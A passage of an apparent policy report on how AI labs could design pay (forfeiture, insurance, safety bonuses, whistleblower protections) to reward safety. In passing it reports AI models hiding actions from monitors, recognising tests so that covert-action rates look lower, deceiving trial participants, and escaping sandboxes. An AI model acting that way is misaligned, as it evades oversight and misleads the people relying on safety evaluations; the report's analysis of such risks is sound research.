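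Windfall equity could also restore the incentive to take risks that debt-like pay is meant to offset. Suppose a cautious strategy has a 20% chance of a hugely beneficial outcome and otherwise leads to modest progress. A faster strategy has a 30% chance of the same outcome and a 20% chance of disaster. Windfall equity pays nothing for modest progress or disaster, so the faster strategy raises its expected payout by half. To avoid favoring the faster strategy, windfall equity would have to pay a substantial amount for modest but safe progress too, which would make it much more like a fixed claim that the lab cancels after a disaster.

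## Why forfeiture is weak against catastrophes and late harms

No forfeiture design can take more from an employee than the pay still at risk, but the worst AI accidents could cost thousands of times as much. Legal liability has the same limit when people or companies can't afford to pay for the damage they do.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 one, because that is the most they can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on training the staff of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

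An employee facing forfeiture is in the same position as the utility, but stands to lose deferred pay instead of assets. Suppose a senior manager at a lab has $5 million at risk and can ship on time by cutting a corner that adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Even if the lab were certain to cancel all of the $5 million after a disaster, the manager's expected loss is only $50,000. Shipping on time might be worth $500,000 to them, close to the $480,000 that a delay costs the employee in the worked example, so on money alone the manager would cut the corner.

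If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, cutting the corner costs other people $100 million on average, or 2,000 times what it costs the manager. The table shows how much pay would have to be at risk to outweigh the $500,000 gain. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about discovery, attribution and enforcement, which together give a 17.5% chance of a penalty after a failure. That chance may be too low for a disaster, because people would notice it.

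| Added chance of disaster | Pay at risk needed if a penalty is certain | Pay at risk needed if a penalty is 17.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $5 million | $29 million |
| 1 percentage point | $50 million | $286 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $500 million | $2.9 billion |

The average Anthropic employee's equity, about $44 million, would fall short of the $50 million in the middle row even if the lab could cancel it all. Reducing the manager's gain from shipping on time would greatly lower the amount that must be at risk. If the lab paid the manager mostly in cash, so that shipping on time was worth only $20,000 to them, $2 million at risk would be enough when the penalty is certain.

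### Harm larger than the stake

The threat of forfeiting $5 million can deter a manager from risking a disaster that would cost far more, if the disaster is likely enough. Cutting a corner that added 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster would cost the manager $1 million on average, twice the $500,000 gain, whether the damage came to $10 million or $10 billion. The incentive fails when the harm is huge and the chance is small, because the manager's expected loss then justifies far less care than society wants.

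A company can give employees more to lose from dismissal by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere. Shavell's later paper *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) gives the example of a nuclear control-room operator whose market wage is $50,000 but who could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. The company may find it worthwhile to pay the operator $70,000. Society might be better off if it paid $120,000, but the company counts the extra pay as a cost, while for society it is only a transfer to the operator.

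The same approach would be very expensive at a lab. Raising the stakes of 20 decision makers from $5 million to $50 million each, on top of their normal pay, would cost $900 million.

### Harm after the deferral ends

If pay were deferred for four years, malus would not cover harms that surfaced later. Roughly 30% of bad outcomes at UK banks took more than four years to surface. Some AI harms could take much longer, for example if a terrorist group spent years turning a model's advice into a weapon.

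A lab could defer a few leaders' pay for ten years. On the earlier assumptions, an employee with a 10% discount rate would want about $118,000 extra for each $200,000 deferred that long. The extra pay would total $2.4 million a year for 20 decision makers, compared with $355 million for all 3,000 staff.

But a longer wait does little to deter leaders who are already rich. For an Anthropic founder, even $2 million of deferred awards would be less than 1% of the proceeds from selling stock at the listing.

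### Harm that destroys the company, the courts or the value of money

If an accident bankrupts a lab, unvested stock becomes worthless whether or not anyone was at fault, so malus adds no penalty. Holding deferred pay in a separate trust, as with safety-contingent debt, fixes this part of the problem.

A separate trust doesn't help if the legal system stops working. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that nobody could enforce a damages award after a large enough catastrophe. A panel's decision to cancel someone's pay would be just as unenforceable.

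If money lost its value, careful and careless employees' awards would be equally worthless, but the careless employee would have enjoyed the $500,000 beforehand. Anyone who takes this outcome seriously has much stronger reasons than pay to avoid it, starting with their own survival, and forfeiture adds nothing to those reasons.

### Harm that nobody can trace to one decision

Weil gives an example in which Meta releases a model's weights and Chinese labs learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases a system that causes harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. A panel at Meta would have just as much trouble penalising the manager who approved releasing the weights, and would probably never hear the case, because the accident happened at another company.

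Even a direct harm can be hard to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of a cyberattack might never learn that the criminal used an AI tool to find the software flaw and write the attack. If the chance of tracing a disaster to the right person were 5%, the manager who adds 1 percentage point to the risk would need $1 billion at stake, even if the lab enforced every penalty.

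Forfeiture also can't penalise a lab's staff for failing to do safety research or to share it with rivals. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability can't do this either, because research that benefits everyone is a public good.

### People who expect no disaster, or expect one anyway

The calculations so far use the true risk, but an employee responds to the risk they perceive. A manager who thinks that cutting the corner adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of disaster, when it really adds 1, sees an expected loss of $500. Raising the stake tenfold would increase this to only $5,000.

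This kind of optimism may be common at AI labs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects overconfidence to be widespread in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Trout also cites experiments in which insurance did less to make people careless when the risk was very unlikely, perhaps because they never noticed such small risks. If so, employees may also overlook the threat of losing pay in a very unlikely event.

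Pessimists can be just as hard to deter. Suppose an employee puts the chance of disaster at 30% whatever they do, perhaps because they expect a rival to build the same model next month. They then believe that cutting a corner adds nothing to the risk of disaster, so their expected loss from doing it is zero. They may also value all deferred pay less because they see a 30% chance of losing it anyway, which makes it a weaker deterrent to ordinary carelessness too.

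### Penalising near misses and skipped steps

A lab doesn't have to wait for a disaster before it cancels pay. Similarly, Weil proposes that courts impose extra damages for a small accident that could easily have been much worse. For example, suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

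American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike damages that are a large multiple of the actual harm. A lab can write a broader trigger for forfeiture into the terms of its pay awards, as far as the law allows. The table shows the effect on the manager with $5 million at risk, assuming that cutting the corner leads to a near miss 20% of the time.

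| What the lab penalises | Chance that it follows from cutting the corner | Expected loss if a penalty is certain | Expected loss if a penalty is 17.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1% | $50,000 | $8,750 |
| Near miss | 20% | $1 million | $175,000 |
| Skipped step | 100% | $5 million | $875,000 |

In the last column, only the penalty for the skipped step outweighs the $500,000 gain. This penalty also avoids most of the limits above. The lab can find a skipped step in its records within months, while the company and the courts still exist, and the penalty can deter even a manager who doesn't believe the disaster will happen, as long as they expect somebody to check.

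Shavell's 1986 model supports penalizing employees for skipped safety steps. If people are liable for every accident they cause, taking care only makes a penalty less likely. If they are liable only when negligent, taking proper care removes the penalty altogether, so they will take it even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. Employees facing a penalty for skipped steps can similarly keep their pay by doing what the safety framework requires.

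The drawback is that this encourages people to follow established safety practices but not to look for better ones. Weil makes the same criticism of how negligence law would affect labs. Looking for better practices matters a lot because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe.

Penalties for near misses cover more cases, but they depend on warning signs before a disaster. If a model behaved well until it could do serious damage, there might be no near miss to penalise. Staff could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and says the penalty should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. For example, a lab could treat a model that hid its actions from a monitor as far more serious than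 one that gave a customer a wrong price, even if the wrong price cost more.

### Making the company pay

Another remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to someone who has more money and can control the person taking the risk, most obviously the lab. If the lab had to pay for a $10 billion disaster, a shortcut that added 1 percentage point to the risk would cost it $100 million on average, so it would have a strong reason to check the manager's work.

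This depends on the lab being able to pay and on someone forcing it to. Trout asked which developers could survive $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 Alphabet and Meta clearly could, but it was doubtful that Anthropic or OpenAI could. Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash, enough to cover that amount several times over, but a $1 trillion catastrophe would still bankrupt it. California's frontier AI law adds little pressure because it caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. Any larger payment would have to come from lawsuits.

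### When insurers would reduce the risk

A law could also require labs to insure against catastrophes. Suppose a lab must carry $2 billion of cover, and its insurer can see that a manager has skipped some tests. If skipping them adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a full payout, the fair premium rises by $20 million. The lab then pays for the risk straight away, and the insurer's estimate of the danger matters more than the manager's. Weil also values compulsory insurance because it brings in a more cautious decision maker.

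If the insurer can't see how careful the lab is, the premium won't depend on it, and insurance will weaken the lab's incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, a company with full cover and a fixed premium takes no care. Labs are also unlikely to buy enough cover voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so if they bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would go toward losses they would never have to pay themselves.

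The best evidence that compulsory insurance can work comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums partly on each company's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. But insurers in Texas could learn from many drillers with long records, and there are only a handful of frontier labs.

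Trout argues that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if the law sets it up carefully:

- It should cover only the few developers at the frontier and name the catastrophic risks that policies can't exclude. Otherwise insurers would spend their effort on small, frequent claims.
- It should require at least about $2 billion of cover. With that much to lose, an insurer can't afford to wait for claims to teach it about the risk.
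- It should bar captives, which are insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company. A captive would have little reason to challenge its parent.
- It should lead to a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, which the labs would own together. If the labs refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool. A single insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it funded, instead of losing it to competitors.

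In the nuclear industry, American Nuclear Insurers similarly employs engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual for AI labs, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout and Dattani both have a commercial interest in their proposals, since Trout works for an AI insurance company and Dattani co-founded one.

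An insurer of this kind could strengthen a lab's pay scheme by requiring the lab to defer its decision makers' pay and checking whether it ever cancels any of that pay. Insurers that cover cyberattacks often set similar conditions, such as requiring customers to use multi-factor authentication.

### Why insurers might fail

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this, because cyber insurers have mostly failed to make companies more secure. These insurers had little data, since companies kept most incidents secret. They judged security through questionnaires that missed important technical details, so they usually based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and better security earned little or no discount. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also sent in lawyers to limit customers' liability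 after an attack, so sometimes nobody recorded which safeguards had failed.

Trout accepts that pricing the risk at each lab would be very hard, but replies that insurers can make specific safeguards a condition of cover. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a lab's work would make the lab pay something for risks it now ignores, and might slow it down. This is a reasonable defence of insurance as a way to restrain the whole company, but it is less convincing as a way to catch a manager who skips tests, because skipping them wouldn't change a crude premium.

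Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the cover. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that they have been retreating from AI risks. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million, so Trout's plan needs a mutual or a compulsory pool. Requiring $2 billion of cover could also shut out smaller labs. Shavell (2005) warns about this side effect more generally in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

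Insurance can also cover only so much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could barely cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, and could not cover the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (reported in Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

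### The harms that forfeiture can plausibly deter

If an employee has $5 million at risk and a 17.5% chance of being penalized once harm occurs, forfeiture that depends on actual harm deters a shortcut worth $500,000 to the employee only if the shortcut raises the chance of that harm by at least 57 percentage points. Few shortcuts are that dangerous. For a manager paid mostly in cash who faces the same penalty but would gain only $20,000, the threshold falls to about 2.3 points, which is low enough to deter many ordinary kinds of carelessness.

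Forfeiture is therefore a plausible deterrent to failures that are fairly likely, surface within about four years, and can be tied to a few people through the lab's records. Examples include a model escaping from a badly configured sandbox, or a thief copying weights through an access route that somebody forgot to close, if the lab discovers the theft in time. Forfeiture might deter such failures even when the damage could run to billions of dollars, as long as the lab and the courts would survive it.

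For rare catastrophes, the lab has to penalise staff for skipping tests or hiding results, and this works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Forfeiture gives staff almost no reason to avoid harms that come from races between labs or from dangers that nobody foresaw.

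## Paying bonuses and promotions for safety work

Forfeiture can make staff run the tests a lab already requires, but it gives them no reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. A bonus or promotion might give them one, but the effort somebody puts into looking for a model's flaws is hard for a lab to see, unlike whether the model came out on time.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

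*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and writing. One teacher in South Carolina even gave her pupils the answers.

The reasoning goes as follows:

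1. The employee decides how to divide their time. They care about how much they work in total, but not about which task they do.
2. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus for whatever it can measure.
3. A larger bonus makes each hour spent on unmeasured tasks more expensive to the employee, who therefore spends less time on them.
4. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better by paying a flat salary, even though the bonus would have made the employee work harder.

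Suppose an engineer on a flat salary works 40 hours a week. At their manager's request, they spend 20 hours preparing a release and 20 on safety checks. The value of each kind of work, in thousands of dollars, is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours on either task are worth the most. The lab then offers a bonus for release speed, and the engineer works 50 hours a week to earn it.

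| | Hours on the release | Hours on checks | Value of the week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 20 | 20 | $8,900 |
| Speed bonus, engineer drops the checks | 50 | 0 | $7,100 |
| Speed bonus, engineer keeps some checks | 40 | 10 | $9,500 |

If the engineer drops the checks, the lab gets ten more hours of work but is still worse off, even before it pays the bonus. The bonus raises the value of the work only if the engineer still spends more than five hours a week on checks out of conscience. Since the lab can't see the checks, it doesn't know whether the engineer does this.

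The model also gives a rule for the size of the bonus. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an extra hour of release work is

*b* = *S* − *k* × *C*

where *S* is the value of that hour, *C* is the value of an hour of checks, and *k* is the number of hours of checks that the engineer gives up for each extra hour on the release. If *S* is $100, *C* is $150 and *k* is 0.5, the bonus should be $25 an hour instead of $100. If each extra hour on the release replaces a full hour of checks, *b* is −$50, so the lab should discourage extra release work.

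Most employees dislike risk, so they want more pay if their bonus depends partly on luck. In the model, this extra pay rises with the square of the bonus rate, so doubling the rate quadruples it. A noisy measure of safety is therefore a poor basis for a large bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. Where possible, they say, the employer should split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for steadier pay. A lab does some of this when it hires separate risk evaluators, but the split is never complete because the engineer preparing a release still decides whether to leave a monitor running.

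Consistent with the model, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at US companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts, apparently because managers raised workloads or cut safety spending to hit the target.

### Safety bonuses in heavy industry

Labs could also measure safety and pay for it, but such bonuses can pay out even after a fatal accident. On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The next spring, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Safety counted for a quarter of its executives' bonuses, and they received about two thirds of the safety portion.

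The company had applied its formula correctly. One measure was the company-wide rate of recordable incidents, which counts a death and a broken finger as one incident each, so a good year elsewhere could outweigh the disaster. The board could have overridden the formula, as it had for 2009, when it withheld bonuses after four workers died. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

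BP already had a warning about this kind of measure. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found that half of the refinery's bonus scheme depended on costs and a tenth on safety, measured by injuries to individual workers. A separate panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that its refineries were unlikely to explode. On the day of the 2010 blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day.

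Neither case shows that the bonuses caused the accident. The flaw in the measure is clearer, because slips and falls are common and have little to do with blowouts. A lab would make the same mistake if it paid staff for reducing the number of offensive answers from its chatbot, then treated the improvement as evidence about catastrophic risk.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, based all bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety, compliance and the control of operational risk. This is about as strong as a safety bonus can get, but a single quarter straight after a disaster is too short and unusual a period to judge whether it worked.

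Paying for low injury counts can also lead people to hide injuries. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed 110 American industrial workers whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. The researchers thought the company's safety incentives had contributed indirectly to the underreporting. Workers also gave other reasons for not reporting, such as fear of reprisal, so the survey can't show how much the incentives mattered. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office estimated that a quarter of US manufacturers had such schemes, but it found little research on whether they suppressed reports.

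### Environmental and social targets in executive pay

Many companies now tie executives' bonuses to goals such as cutting emissions or improving staff diversity. Like AI safety, these goals matter to outsiders and are hard to measure. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) found such targets in the chief executive's pay at just over half of the S&P 100 companies. At the companies that disclosed how much pay depended on these targets, the share was usually 1.5% to 3% of total pay.

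Executives nearly always hit the environmental and social targets in their pay plans. Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found in *ESG Overperformance?* that only 2% of S&P 500 companies disclosing results missed all these targets, while 22% missed all their financial ones. It seems likelier that the targets are easy, though executives may be better at cutting emissions than at raising profits.

The best evidence in favour of paying for safety work comes from Cohen and colleagues (2023), who studied executive pay tied to environmental, social and governance targets at more than 4,000 companies in 21 countries. The share of companies using such targets rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021, and companies that adopted them tended to improve on the outcomes they targeted. But a board that has already decided to cut emissions may also be more likely to tie pay to that goal, so the pay terms may explain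 only part of the improvement.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft's attempt to pay its leaders for better cybersecurity is probably the closest well-documented precedent for an AI lab. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior US officials. A government review board blamed the breach on avoidable errors and Microsoft's weak security culture. Russian hackers then got into Microsoft's own systems.

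In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president told Congress in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024) that the company also wanted to reward every employee for finding, reporting and helping to fix security problems. According to a letter quoted by GeekWire, from that July the board's compensation committee would base a third of the individual part of each leader's bonus on its assessment of their security work. The committee also considers the opinion of an independent third party, which ITPro describes as unidentified.

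According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), security made up 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target cash bonus. The board could score this part from 0% to 200% and chose 140%, making it worth $1.05 million.

| Part of Nadella's pay, fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Security part of the bonus, at target | $750,000 |
| Security part, as paid | $1,050,000 |
| Security part, highest possible | $1,500,000 |
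| Whole cash bonus, as paid | $9,555,000 |
| Stock award, at target | $50,000,000 |

His total pay that year was $96.5 million (Coacci, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s pay hits a record $96.5 million*), so security accounted for about 1.1% of it. The performance targets for the stock award were all for revenue growth, and the company adjusts the result for shareholder returns. Revenue growth from Xbox games and services alone counted for 15% of those targets, or $7.5 million of the award, ten times as much as security.

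The board justified the 140% score mostly by citing activity. Nadella had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, launched a programme with European governments and extended help to more than 700 rural American hospitals. The board also credited him with measurable progress in areas such as protecting identity systems, but published no measurements. The security score was the lowest of his three operational scores, though still well above target.

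After the breaches, Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for fiscal 2024, and in a one-off decision it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. That cut was more than three times the most he could earn a year later from the security part of the bonus formula. Microsoft still credited him with "rapid improvements in security practices" in its 2024 proxy statement, Fortune (2024) reported.

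His pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. A 5% drop in Xbox content revenue helped reduce his bonus, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026).

Microsoft also added security to every employee's performance review in 2024, but did not say how much it could affect their pay, GeekWire reported. Security later became the only priority that every employee's review must include, according to People Matters. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security training, which is among the results Microsoft has publicised.

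None of this shows whether Microsoft became harder to attack. In July 2025, weeks after the fiscal year in which Nadella scored 140%, hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. The attacks don't prove that the pay scheme failed, since much of the code was older than the scheme.

At the same 1.1%, about $10,000 of the $900,000 package in the worked example would depend on safety, compared with the $480,000 the employee could lose from a delay. No frontier lab seems to have published a formula for safety bonuses or promotions, though labs may well consider safety work in internal reviews.

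### How staff could game a lab's safety metrics

A lab that wants to reward safety work by formula could count several things. Staff could improve their score on each one without making a model safer, much as Wells Fargo's branch staff met sales targets by opening accounts nobody wanted. In the table, "red-teamers" are people who attack a model to find its flaws.

| Metric | How to raise the score without improving safety |
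|---|---|
| Evaluations passed | Choose easy tests, train on similar questions, or rerun a test until the model passes |
| Few incidents | Monitor less, or grade incidents as minor |
| Flaws found by red-teamers | Report one flaw as ten, or look only where flaws are easy to find |
| Safety papers published | Choose quick topics, or split one result between several papers |
| Deadlines met for safety fixes | Set late deadlines, or ship a weak fix on time |

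Papers look like the hardest of these to fake, because outside researchers can read them. But paying for papers would mostly reward work that labs already want to do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Only one paper was about building deliberately misaligned models to study, and none was about controlling a model that its developer can't trust.

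A bonus of $10,000 per paper would therefore have paid $310,000 for work on human feedback and nothing for work on control. It would also discourage staff from withholding results that would help people misuse a model, a risk that Delaney and colleagues give as one good reason not to publish.

Evaluation scores have a different problem, because some rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A team whose bonus depended on that test could earn it by training a larger model. Scores on other benchmarks in the study did not rise with capability, so a lab could check a test for this correlation before tying bonuses to it.

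Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to spot tests can inflate its safety score. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. If OpenAI had paid a bonus for the lower rate, it would have paid partly for the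 model's skill at spotting tests. The researchers reported this problem themselves, but they would have had less reason to if reporting it had cost them money.

### Rewards that are harder to game

Paying employees for the problems they find avoids some of this, because it rewards bad news. A lab could set aside $2 million a year for 100 awards averaging $20,000, each for a serious flaw that an employee finds before release. The size of an award should depend on how dangerous and how new the flaw is, so that nobody gains by splitting one flaw into ten reports. The finder should get the award whether or not the flaw delays the launch.

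An engineer could leave a flaw in place for a friend to find, then split the $20,000 award with them. Making people who built the component ineligible doesn't prevent this, though it means two people have to keep the secret. Staff might also delay reporting a small flaw in the hope that it becomes serious. The awards should therefore be small compared with what an employee would lose for hiding a flaw.

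Some safety work turns up no flaws, and an expert panel could reward that work later. The lab might set aside $50,000 for an evaluator and let the panel decide how much of it to pay after two years, when it knows which dangers the evaluator's tests caught and which they missed. Gaming a test is harder when nobody knows in advance exactly what the panel will value. However, the experts may favour their friends or the theories they like, and if the model later fails, they may see a reasonable judgement as careless. The delay also makes the bonus worth less to the evaluator. Someone who discounts future money at 10% a year would value the full $50,000 at about $41,000 today.

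Outside assessors are less likely than colleagues to favour an employee, and they can check the records behind a bonus. If they reran a random 10% of an evaluator's tests, they would have a 10% chance of catching any one false result and a 72% chance of catching at least one of twelve. But an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The lab can reduce this incentive by assigning assessors at random and paying them a fixed fee, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The assessors' dependence on existing tests is harder to fix, because accurately rerunning a poor test doesn't improve it.

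Promotions can matter more than any of these bonuses. Suppose a promotion pays an extra $150,000 a year for four years, and an engineer has a 30% chance of getting one after launching a product but only 15% after spending the same time on safety. The difference is worth $90,000 on average, so a $20,000 safety bonus wouldn't make up for it.

A lab could close the gap between safety staff and engineers by giving them the same job levels and pay, and about the same chance of promotion. Promotion committees would include senior safety researchers and treat a well-founded decision to cancel a launch as an achievement. However, equal promotion rates wouldn't guarantee equal ability or influence, and a senior title is of little use to an evaluator whom product managers can ignore. Committees with little evidence to judge by may also resort to counting papers.

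The remaining option, and the one that follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is to weaken the rewards for speed. Suppose a lab pays each engineer $50,000 when a model launches on time, which happens 80% of the time. It could cut this bonus to $10,000 and raise each salary by $32,000. Average pay would stay the same, nobody would have to measure safety, and an engineer whose safety checks delayed a launch would lose $10,000 instead of $50,000. But launches might slip for reasons unrelated to safety, and engineers who work fast might leave for labs that reward speed.

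Smaller launch bonuses would also leave the largest reward for speed in place, since a delay could still cost the same engineer $480,000 on their shares. For staff with a lot of equity, a lab therefore has to deal with the shares before the bonuses. For recent hires and people paid in cash, smaller launch bonuses and equal chances of promotion are probably the best place to start, with modest awards for finding flaws. A formula based on safety scores is the option most likely to repeat what happened at Transocean.

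## Protecting whistleblowers' equity and paying for reports

A $20,000 award for finding a flaw does little for an employee whose managers don't want to hear about it. That employee may have to go to the board or a regulator. If the lab then dismisses them a year after they joined, they lose $1.8 million of unvested units, and at a private lab they may also struggle to sell the shares they already own. These losses result from terms that the lab writes and can change.

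### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the early 2020s OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, which gave holders a share of future profits. Holders could sell them only at tender offers run by the company. New employees agreed in their paperwork to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones.

A general release is normally only a promise not to sue. The release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and a ban on disclosing the agreement. Even people who signed had reason to stay quiet, because OpenAI could exclude them from tender offers.

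Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, left in 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected this to cost him nearly $2 million of vested equity (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the news site Vox published the agreement's terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision that allowed this and that the company had never used it.

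If so, the threat cost OpenAI nothing. Departing employees had to decide whether to risk their savings, and those who signed could not tell anyone why they were staying silent.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs not to punish critics by withholding vested equity, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to tolerate public warnings when other routes had failed. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were "not yet regulated", as the Institute for Law & AI recounts. Its equity request was fairly modest because it did not cover unvested units.

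OpenAI also faced a complaint to the SEC that year. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers alleged that its agreements required staff to seek approval before telling federal agencies anything and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators and says it has since corrected the agreements.

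### A resignation and three dismissals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

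Coxon probably made his warning more credible by giving up his equity, as Greenblatt's argument about costly alarms would predict. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the race would eventually force labs to do so. Nobody retaliated against him, so a term against retaliation would not have saved his equity.

Weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. These dismissals are harder to judge. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

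The researchers set out their side in posts and a joint letter, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.
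- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and agreed with the recommendations in their letter. METR declined to comment.

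OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers said their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons, since remaining employees can't see them either.

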